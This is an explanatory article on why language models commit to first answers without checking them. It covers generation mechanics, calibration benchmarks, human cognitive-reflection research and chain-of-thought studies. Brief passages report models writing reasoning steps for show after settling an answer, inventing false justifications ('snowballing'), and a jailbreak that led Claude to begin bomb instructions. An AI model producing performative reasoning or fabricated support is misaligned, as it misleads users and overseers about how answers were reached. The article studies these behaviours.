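# Why language models give a first answer without checking it, and how that differs from deliberate self-verification

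## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as checking it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and build an answer one token at a time. Nothing in that process requires a model to test an answer before stating it, so a wrong answer can sound as fluent and confident as a right one.

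A model's first-pass answer is the one it commits to before any step that tests it. Self-verification is a step in which the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and the result can change its final answer. Many current models verify some of their answers, but this is extra work on top of producing text, and a reader often cannot tell whether a particular reply was verified. People also often leave their first answers unchecked.

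### The generation loop

Suppose a user asks a language model whether there is a seahorse emoji. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network then processes all the text so far in a single run, called a forward pass, which produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. "Yes" might get a high probability, "No" a lower one, and nearly all the other tokens tiny ones. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. If it picks "Yes", the network runs again on the question plus "Yes". This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a preset maximum length, a limit that *BEAVER* (2025) includes in its formal description of the loop.

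The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor measures how likely one piece of text is to follow another, not whether the answer is true. Truth affects these probabilities indirectly, to the extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones.

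The Unicode standard contains no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 chatbots drew some public attention for claiming that it did. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 began with "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji!" and printed a unicorn. Claude then wrote that this was a unicorn, offered a wave instead, and took that back as well. ChatGPT did much the same at greater length. Every wrong emoji stayed in place because the loop only adds to the end of the text, and each new pass reads the earlier mistakes along with the question. Claude withdrew both emojis but not its main error, and finished by insisting that a seahorse emoji definitely exists. Google's AI Mode answered the same question correctly, starting with "No".

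*Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares the usual kind of language model with diffusion models for text, which start from a fully masked passage and fill in all the gaps in parallel. A diffusion model can also blank out a token and fill it again when its confidence in that token is low, but low confidence in a token is not the same as the token being false.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a larger model then accepts or rejects them in a single forward pass. Engineers call this second step "verification", which is easy to misread as a check on whether the content is true. The procedure saves time, and *AutoAssumption* (2026) includes a proof that the resulting text follows exactly the distribution that the larger model would have produced alone. If the larger model would have said yes to the seahorse, the verified text will contain the same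 answer. Researchers who want to test the content during generation have to add a separate check. *Token-Guard* (2026) describes a procedure that scores a generated passage, keeps it if the score clears a threshold and rewrites it if not.

### What "single-pass" does and does not mean

A language model cannot take back a token it has already produced, but it can still correct its answer, for example by writing "no, that is a unicorn" and going on to a different conclusion. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself", which is true of the tokens but not of the answer. This limit should not be taken to mean that an early error ruins everything after it, or that a model produces words without regard to where the sentence is going.

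A single pass can also include intermediate steps and planning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal representation of Texas came between the question and the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped it for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model planned rhymes in advance. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", it had "rabbit" active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

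How far ahead models plan in this way is less settled. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models from the Qwen-3 family openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly continued with "an" because a representation of "accountant" was already active, and switching such representations off made "an" less likely. Smaller models mostly wrote "a". In rhyming couplets, even the larger models often represented a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to reach it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the largest models of three families. Replacing that state redirected the rhyme in only one of them, Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples. In the others, the information was present at the line break but had almost no effect there. *Large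 Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that planning strength drops steeply with distance.

Language models do plan ahead, then, but mostly over short ranges, and the ability varies between models. Planning also doesn't test whether an answer is true. A model that has settled on the wrong profession will still choose the right article, "a" or "an", to go before it. The computer scientist Mor Geva says in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, that one pass can connect only a limited number of facts. Corrections may also come late. When a trick prompt led Claude to start giving bomb-making instructions, Anthropic found that the model refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence. "Single-pass" therefore means that the process doesn't require a check, though it does not rule one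 out.

### From a plain reply to an agent

Products that use this same loop can behave very differently. In a plain chat reply, the answer starts at or near the first token. With a chain of thought, the model writes out working before or around its answer. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) represents this as a question, a series of reasoning steps and a final response. The working becomes part of the text, so later passes can build on it. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write long working before it answers, and this training can also teach it to check as it goes. An agent can also use tools to run code or open a web page, and the result is added to the text the model reads on its next pass.

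All of these are in everyday use in late 2026, though not equally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on ChatGPT's free plan and cheap Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, set by default to "Instant" for fast everyday replies. They can select "Think" for harder questions. Subscribers to Plus, the next plan up, can choose Medium or High thinking, and more expensive plans offer higher settings. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) called the Instant setting "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". Instant is the closest setting in the current product to a plain chat reply, and it is what people get if they type a question without changing anything. The distinction between replying and thinking is now slightly less clear, because a GPT-6 response may begin to appear while the model is still thinking.

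People other than programmers now use agents too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 announced that ChatGPT Work, its agent for general tasks, could act on some websites that need a login, so a user can hand over a task "and step away while it keeps working". Some actions still need approval, but the agent can finish the rest before anyone looks at them.

### Four activities that go by the name of checking

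Suppose a model has added 36 and 59 and written 85. (The sum is 95.) "Check that" could set off any of four activities.

The model could re-read the text, and in a sense it already does, because every forward pass runs over all of it, including the 85. Re-reading may reveal the mistake, or may just make 85 look familiar.

The model could output a confidence level with its answer, such as "I am 90% sure," but this does not test whether the sum is correct.

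A model could check an answer by re-deriving it, which means working the problem again from the beginning and comparing the results. Researchers do this by sampling many independent answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines a confidence score as the share of samples that give the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten score 0.7. Agreement is informative as long as the attempts do not share a mistake. If the model misreads the question the same way every time, it will give the same wrong answer in every sample and score 1.0.

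A language model could also test its answer against something outside itself, such as a calculator. This is called an external check because the result does not depend on the model's own judgement. AlphaProof, a Google system for Olympiad problems, wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. According to Communications of the ACM, Lean's checker rejected attempts until one passed.

A step counts as a check only if its result can conflict with the answer and change the output. A calculator's result can conflict with the answer, but if the model reads 95 from the calculator and still reports 85, no check has taken place. A statement of 20% confidence conflicts with the answer in a sense, and it becomes part of a check once something acts on it, such as software that withholds any answer below 50% confidence. Re-reading that would end in "yes, that is correct" whatever the answer was is not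 a check, because its result can never conflict with the answer.

Whether a step counts as a check depends on what it could do, so a transcript alone is rarely enough to tell. When an answer is already right, a sound check and an empty one both leave it unchanged. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by making small changes to the numbers in a model's earlier working, leaving a correct self-verification step in place, and having the model answer immediately. In one of their examples, the model followed the verification step and recovered the right answer. In another, it ignored the step and gave a wrong answer.

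They turned the idea into a score for each step of a chain of thought. The score averages how much corrupting the step changes the probability of the model's final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted too. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning that corrupting them changed the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point. For the much larger Kimi-K2.6, the share was about 35%. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification steps. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly destroyed accuracy.

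*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports observational data on 314 cases containing 1,704 reasoning steps that its method had flagged as confabulated, meaning written for show after the model had settled on an answer. The answer never changed in any of these cases. This is consistent with empty checking, but it is weaker evidence than the interference experiments because it covers only flagged steps and cannot show what would have happened at those steps if the model had been given a different answer.

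### Token probability, stated confidence and calibration

A model's "confidence" can mean either its token probability or its stated confidence. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words it produced. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini classifies the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" into one of four categories, giving "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, in words or as a number, and the model generates that statement token by token like any other text. Chat users normally see only the stated confidence.

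Either number is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so answers given at 80% should be right 80% of the time. If a model answers ten questions, states 80% confidence each time, and gets six right, its stated confidence is 20 points too high. If the token probability of those answers averaged 95%, that measure is 35 points too high, so the two measures can be off by different amounts on the same answers. Had the model stated 60% each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not have shown which four answers were wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7. A model can therefore be well calibrated over a set of answers without checking any of them.

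ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured stated confidence in 15 models, none of them now the newest, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Their main measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages over all answers, so lower is better. The ten answers above score 0.28 at a claimed 80% and 0.24 at an honest 60%. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of random guessing at an admitted 25%. That sounds damning, but the honest 60% model would miss the mark as well, because the score also penalises uncertainty. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is harder to excuse. It scored 0.367, and a perfectly calibrated model cannot be expected to score worse than 0.25 whatever its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both came in at 0.103, about level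 with a human volunteer.

A claim of "80% sure" can therefore be much more reliable from one model than from another, and developers seldom publish the data that would show the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

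## The bat-and-ball problem and how people check a first answer

People also give confident wrong answers that they could have checked in seconds. In the best-known example, a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents at once, because $1.10 splits neatly into $1.00 and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00 more, or $1.10, and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

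*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) uses the bat-and-ball problem as the first of three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. The second asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The correct answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting one is 100. The third asks when a patch of lily pads covers half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The correct answer is day 47, and the tempting one is day 24.

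Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates, in 35 studies. A third got every question wrong and 17% got all three right. Even at MIT, which had the best results, fewer than half got all three right, and at the University of Toledo only 5% did. *Upon Repeated Reflection* reports that on the bat-and-ball problem alone, 43.5% of a sample of online workers answered 5 cents, 53.2% answered 10 cents, and very few gave any other answer.

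Frederick found that people do much better on a version of the problem with less round numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer suggests itself in that version, so the arithmetic is not what stops people in the original. The test papers also showed signs of checking. Some people had written 10 cents, crossed it out and put 5, but nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 thought the puzzle was easy and guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer.

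### When a second look does not help

Frederick returned to the puzzle with Andrew Meyer in 2023, in 59 studies with 72,310 participants. They write in their abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), that the mistaken intuition "often survives whatever further reflection can be induced". In five of the studies, they printed a warning beside the puzzle, for instance that many people get it wrong because they don't take the time to check. The warnings helped, "but not by much", as Upworthy quotes them. Telling people that the answer was not 10 cents raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, but many still failed to find the correct answer, 5 cents.

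One version of the bat-and-ball problem used prices a hundred times higher, told people the answer was $5 and asked them to type 5 in the blank. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), 23% still got it wrong. The economist who wrote the post wonders whether some of them were joking and would have liked to see the test repeated with money at stake, but doubts that joking explains the result.

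Another experiment suggests why rechecking an answer can fail. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. A second group worked out the prices from the puzzle, and most of them got the same two numbers. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from the business school at Meyer's university, CUHK, reports that hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three-quarters of the second group tried to argue that they did. These people did check, but they distorted an easy subtraction to fit the answer they already had.

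### What prompts people to check

People can't check every answer they think of. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues think the answers people check are largely determined by a feeling of rightness, a sense of being correct that comes with an intuitive answer.

Researchers use two-response experiments to study how people check a first answer. People first give the quickest answer they can and rate how right it feels. They then answer again, taking as much time as they want, while the experimenters record how long they rethink and whether they change their answer. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) reviews the results, including those of a 2011 study by Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook. The more right the first answer felt, the less time people spent rethinking it and the less often they changed it.

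The feeling that an answer is right is tied more closely to how easily the answer comes to mind than to whether it is correct. On many reasoning tasks, confidence correlates only weakly with accuracy. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long it took people to enter a response and found no effect on the feeling, which seems to depend instead on how fast the answer comes to mind.

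Wang and Thompson's own four experiments show how seldom people want to check their answers. In each, 64 people judged whether the conclusions of 32 short logical arguments followed, and after each one said whether they would like to try it again to improve their score. They wanted to on only 20% to 30% of trials, although in some conditions their accuracy was no better than guessing. They asked to retry slow answers more often than quick ones, but only by 3 to 8 percentage points. The researchers also showed people an irrelevant high or low number before they rated how right their answer felt. A high number made people feel slightly more right but didn't change how often they asked for another try. So the ease of answering may drive the decision to retry, and the reported feeling may mostly reflect that ease.

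Ten cents is a very easy answer to reach in the bat-and-ball problem. Most people who gave the equivalent answer in Meyer and Frederick's studies were 100% sure of it, according to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn’t Easy To Overcome*.

Many people who correctly answer 5 cents do so from the start, rather than thinking of 10 first and correcting it. Bago and De Neys (2019) found this across seven studies, reported in *The Smart System 1*. They collected a first answer under time pressure, while a second task occupied people's attention, and then a final answer after unhurried thought. For people who were right both times, the extra thought confirmed a good intuition.

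Researchers disagree about how often people solve the puzzle by intuition. Meyer objects that participants solved several versions of it, and that many of the "intuitive" successes came late in the series, when participants could have been applying a method they had already worked out. But Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that when people think aloud in experiments, between 20% and 80% of correct responses involve no visible reflection, with the higher rates on the bat and ball. *Slower is not always better* found that correct answers to the puzzle took longer than the answer of 10 cents, but this does not settle the dispute, because the extra time could have been spent confirming a correct first answer or correcting a wrong one.

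Speech involves a much faster kind of checking. In the 1980s the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that speakers monitor themselves with the same system they use to understand other people. They check their words as they say them, and also their inner speech, the words they are about to say. A speaker who catches a mistake in inner speech can stop before saying it, and a listener hears at most a hesitation. Sometimes the first sound gets out, as in "a v–, a horizontal line", where the speaker abandons "vertical" too early to be reacting to the sound of it. Speakers still miss many of their slips.

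### Why noticing an error takes a second signal

A process that judges an answer using exactly the information that produced it can register doubt, but it can't conclude that another answer would have been better. Fleming and Daw (2017) describe this mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*.

In one example, a person has to say whether a pattern on a screen is moving left or right. The brain receives a noisy signal x, which averages −1 when the pattern moves left and +1 when it moves right. The person answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise.

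In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same x. If the two directions are equally likely and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability that the answer is correct is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|/σ²))

Since |x| is never negative, confidence never falls below 0.5. A signal that made "left" more likely would have made the person answer "left". For example, suppose the pattern is moving left, but noise pushes x up to 0.05. With σ = 1, the person wrongly answers "right" with about 52% confidence.

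A second-order system judges the answer using a partly separate signal, y, which has its own noise. Suppose y is −1.5 on the same trial, and the noise in the two signals is unrelated and equally large. Confidence in "right" then drops to about 21%, so the person can tell that the answer was probably a mistake. Confidence based on y alone would be about 5%, but the answer given also counts as evidence, because with this much noise the person picks the correct direction 84% of the time.

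A second-order system catches more errors when its two signals are more independent. The more noise x and y share, the more likely y is to be wrong when x is, and if the two are identical the system is first-order again. Fleming and Daw also describe a case between first-order and second-order, in which confidence depends on the original signal plus evidence that arrives after the choice. Confidence can fall below 0.5 in this case too. Someone who answers 10 cents and then adds up the prices is in roughly this position.

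People quickly detect some of their own errors. In simple laboratory tasks, scalp electrodes pick up a distinctive signal at around the moment of a wrong response, which is hard to explain if the same signal produces both the response and the judgement of whether it was right. Fleming and Daw don't claim that every judgement of confidence is second-order, though. The people who argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100 show how a check can lose its independence from the first answer, since others given the same prices did the subtraction easily.

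A language model's token probability resembles a first-order signal, because the same numbers are used both to select a token and to rate it. When the software always takes the likeliest token, no alternative can have a higher probability. Random sampling is a slight exception, since it sometimes picks a less likely token. Researchers have used trivia questions to study whether models also have a partly separate signal about their answers.

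### The puzzles given to language models

In 2023, older and newer language models performed very differently on puzzles of this kind. For *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) had research assistants write 50 new variants of each question in the Cognitive Reflection Test, so that models could not just recall the published answers. The journal version, with Michal Kosinski as third author, appeared the same year in *Nature Computational Science*.

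In one variant of the bat-and-ball problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The last version of GPT-3 before ChatGPT answered that the rice cooker cost $160. The right answer is $80, and a $160 rice cooker would bring the total to $360. Across all 150 variants, the model gave the tempting wrong answer 86.7% of the time and the correct one 5.3% of the time. Models before it had mostly given numbers that were neither.

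GPT-3 could do the arithmetic, since it got every bat-and-ball variant right when Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase and so turned the problems into plain subtraction. They suggest that the form of the original question makes the result of a simple subtraction the most probable continuation. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the original problems raised the share of correct answers only slightly, to 18%.

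GPT-4 solved 98.6% of the same variants. Hagendorff and Fabi thought the most likely reason was training on written-out reasoning, but OpenAI had published too little about the model for them to be sure.

Both models are now outdated, and a current model that answers "5 cents" may have seen the puzzle in training. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Riddle Riddle* by removing the trick from familiar riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which counting the days is enough to explain. They gave 30 such pairs, ten times each, to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They turned extended thinking off and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation.

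The nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and only 50.7% of the altered ones. Nearly all the errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Every model did worse on the altered set, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least, and it usually detected the change. To test for memorisation, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more often it solved the original and failed the altered version.

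The 100 people who took the same test had the opposite problem. They solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' because the people had unlimited time and the models had no room for working, but the kinds of error clearly differ. On Frederick's puzzle, people go wrong by doing the easy subtraction. The equivalent mistake for a model would be to answer 5 cents after someone has reworded the question so that the bat costs $1.00 rather than $1.00 more than the ball.

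### Is a first-pass answer like fast thinking?

Frederick explained his test with a distinction that Keith Stanovich and Richard West had labelled System 1 and System 2. System 1 is quick and effortless, while System 2 is slower and takes concentration. Daniel Kahneman later popularized them as fast and slow thinking. At first glance, a model's first-pass answer resembles System 1 and a chain of thought resembles System 2.

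GPT-3 gave the same wrong numbers as people, apparently for a related reason, since in both cases an easy calculation replaced the one the question required. Fluency can also mislead a check on a model's reasoning, much as it misleads a person's feeling of rightness. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes software that explores several lines of reasoning and uses a small predictor to decide which to pursue. On the bat-and-ball problem, the predictor can give a high score to the fluent argument for 10 cents, and the program may then never explore the algebra that leads to 5 cents.

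The comparison is weaker as an account of what happens inside the model. Hagendorff and Fabi themselves note that these models have no mechanism like ease or intuition. People take longer to reach a difficult answer, and that delay is one of the cues that prompts them to check it. A model uses one forward pass for each token whether the question is easy or hard, so it has no comparable delay to serve as a cue. It may have other cues, such as a low token probability, but nothing in the basic generation loop uses them to trigger a check.

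People can also reject an answer before giving it. Frederick's respondents could think "10 cents" and drop it without anyone knowing, and Levelt's speakers could stop a word before saying it. In a plain chat reply, however, the model reads its own words only after producing them. A hidden chain of thought is closer to what people do, because the model can write a wrong answer and discard it before the user sees a reply.

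The mapping also carries over a problem from the human theory. De Neys, in *advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, criticises the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. If Bago and De Neys are right about the bat and ball, a fast answer may be correct and slower thinking may add only reassurance. Similarly, a model's first answer isn't wrong just because it came first, and a long chain of thought may only justify it.

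The difference is perhaps clearest when people have no intuition at all. Frederick's example is the square root of 19,163. No number comes to mind, so a person has to work it out (it is about 138.43), use a calculator or give up. A language model always has something to output, because every forward pass predicts a next token. Unless training has taught the model to start with some working or admit that it doesn't know, it can produce a plausible number as readily as it names the capital of France.

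## Prime-number questions and answers given before the working

A model can answer a yes-or-no question in its first token. In 2023, GPT-4 answered "Is 9677 a prime number?" with "No" and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, so a correct factorisation would have proved that 9677 is not prime. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677.

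*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern snowballing. The model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with further false claims, including some it rejects when they come up separately.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, each answered three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and in every case none had. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98% of the time.

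When a model got a question wrong, the researchers took the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. They also repeated the original questions with "Let's think step by step" added.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims rejected in a new session | Wrong answers with "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
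| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | about two-thirds | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

In one case, GPT-4 claimed that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it correctly named his college as Bowdoin. But when the researchers asked separately about its false claim that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth, it repeated the claim.

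The error rates probably make the models look worse than they were. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give one answer would get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. GPT-4 did much worse than chance, which suggests it tended to answer "no" about primes and "yes" about senators and flights. "No" is a sensible guess for a number the model can't test, since only about one in nine numbers in that range is prime.

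The rejection rates for the prime questions have a similar weakness. The correct answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is also "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would seem to recognise its mistake. That tendency can't explain the senator and flight results, where the model had to switch from "yes" to "no".

### Why the order matters

When a reply begins with "No", the model has answered before writing any explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. The "No" does affect what follows, because in ordinary writing it usually comes before reasons for saying no. Zhang and colleagues think the model invents factors because it has learned to continue a text consistently. More random sampling hardly helped, and GPT-4's average error rate stayed between 81% and 84%.

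If a model is asked to write the steps first, its answer can depend on them. Asking this way cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for GPT-3.5 and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. The same prompt had helped the older GPT-3 only slightly on the bat-and-ball problem, so writing out steps doesn't guarantee that the steps will be good.

Later experiments have tested what happens when a model gives its answer before its reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to make a model reason in a set structure stopped helping when other instructions made the model give its conclusion first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which needn't write from left to right. Ordinary models lost a good deal of accuracy when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, but diffusion models didn't, because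 they tend to leave uncertain tokens, such as the final answer, until the reasoning around them has settled. Putting the answer first is therefore harmless if the model can fill it in last. A model that writes from left to right can't do that unless it has already done the working elsewhere, for instance in a hidden chain of thought.

### How much one forward pass can work out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers in which each layer works on the output of the one below. Llama 3 70B, for instance, has 80 layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations a model can perform in sequence before producing the next token is fixed, however hard the question is.

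Some problems don't need many steps in sequence. To count the red cards on a table, a group of people can each count a few and add up the totals. Other problems seem to need one step after another. If someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, the obvious way to find where each cup ends up is to follow the swaps in order. A fixed number of rounds of parallel work is probably not enough once the list of swaps is long.

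William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analyzed this mathematically. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only a fairly small class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those solvable in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) examines how much written steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so that a question a thousand times longer gets about ten more steps, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process that moves between a fixed number of states, including the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends the range to essentially anything a circuit of reasonable size can compute, if the model can write enough steps. Each written token goes back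 in at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can start from where the last one finished.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit on a problem much like the cups. They trained small transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60, where a blind guess is right one time in 60. Without written steps, a two-layer model could follow about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Longer training examples did not change these limits much. Models that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128.

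When the researchers replaced those written results with filler, accuracy fell back to chance. It was also at chance when a model had learned to write down only some of the running results. So the improvement came from the content of the steps rather than from producing more tokens.

The theory doesn't rule out that GPT-4 could correctly say whether 9677 was prime without working it out. It describes what happens as inputs get ever longer, and for prime numbers it also depends on unproved conjectures about computation. Zhang and colleagues note that it applies only above some level of difficulty. A model could in principle memorise all 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, since looking up an answer takes little computational depth. The theory does make it unlikely that one pass contains a general method for testing primes of any size. Without such a method, a model that hasn't memorised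 the answer has to guess, and its first token will look the same whether the answer was memorised or guessed.

### Finding the singer before the singer's mother

A model can also run out of layers on factual questions. To complete "The mother of the singer of Superstition is", it has to find the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother, Lula Mae Hardaway. If it does this in a single pass, it must identify Wonder early enough for the remaining layers to look up his mother.

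In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this process in six models using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the model's internal state from one layer into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers. When the method could read the names, "John Lennon" first became readable at around layer 8 on average and "Yoko Ono" at around layer 17.

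Models sometimes gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately but failed to combine them. In Llama 3 8B, the name linking the two facts appeared at around layer 12 in these failures, compared with layer 9 when the model succeeded. Two of the other models showed no such delay, so it probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue, which gave the model a second run through some of its layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the question. They counted a failure as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and nobody would know in advance which combination to use. Still, the result shows that the knowledge was often in the network, in layers that the pass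 had reached too soon.

Bigger models have more layers but don't necessarily use them well. Mor Geva, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM that larger models still tend to use the first half of their layers to extract a single fact: "There is nothing that pushes the model to do it with fewer layers." Writing out the working is a simpler remedy, because once the model has written "Stevie Wonder", the name is part of the text and the next pass can start retrieving his mother's name at the first layer.

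### Newer models with and without written working

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do on the same questions. The gap in accuracy between answering at once and working first remains, though its size depends heavily on the task.

He and colleagues tested it on open reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B. They let each model write its chain of thought, then replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, it still got about a third right with no working. These models had learned to rely on a chain of thought, so a model trained to answer directly might have done better without one.

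The researchers also cut the chains short. When Qwen3-32B had only the first half of its working on AIME, it got 33% of the answers right, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems. With three-quarters of the working, the figures were 60% and 68%. The model was mostly copying an answer the chain had already reached. Shuffling the sentences of the complete chain lowered accuracy only slightly, presumably because the sentence with the answer was still there.

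On some tasks, written reasoning adds nothing or makes the answer worse. *Large Decision Models* (2026) compared a model's immediate choice between fixed options with its choice after several hundred tokens of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 26 points on WinoGrande, where the model must pick which of two things a sentence refers to, and by 7.5 points on medical exam questions. It made no real difference on ARC, a set of school science questions where the answer depends mostly on whether the model has learned the fact.

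Reasoning before answering lowered accuracy by 16 points on CommitmentBank, where the model has to judge whether a speaker is committed to some claim. With reasoning, the model got 15 items wrong that it had answered correctly at once. In 11 of them, it switched from a correct inference to a neutral answer. This result is based on only 56 items.

Strong models can also fail on small exact problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made errors on 127 × 82, which is 10,414. OpenAI has since replaced it several times, but it was a leading model in January 2026 and could do far harder mathematics. How hard a question is for a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a model needs to work through it before answering.

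### Whether an early mistake ruins the rest

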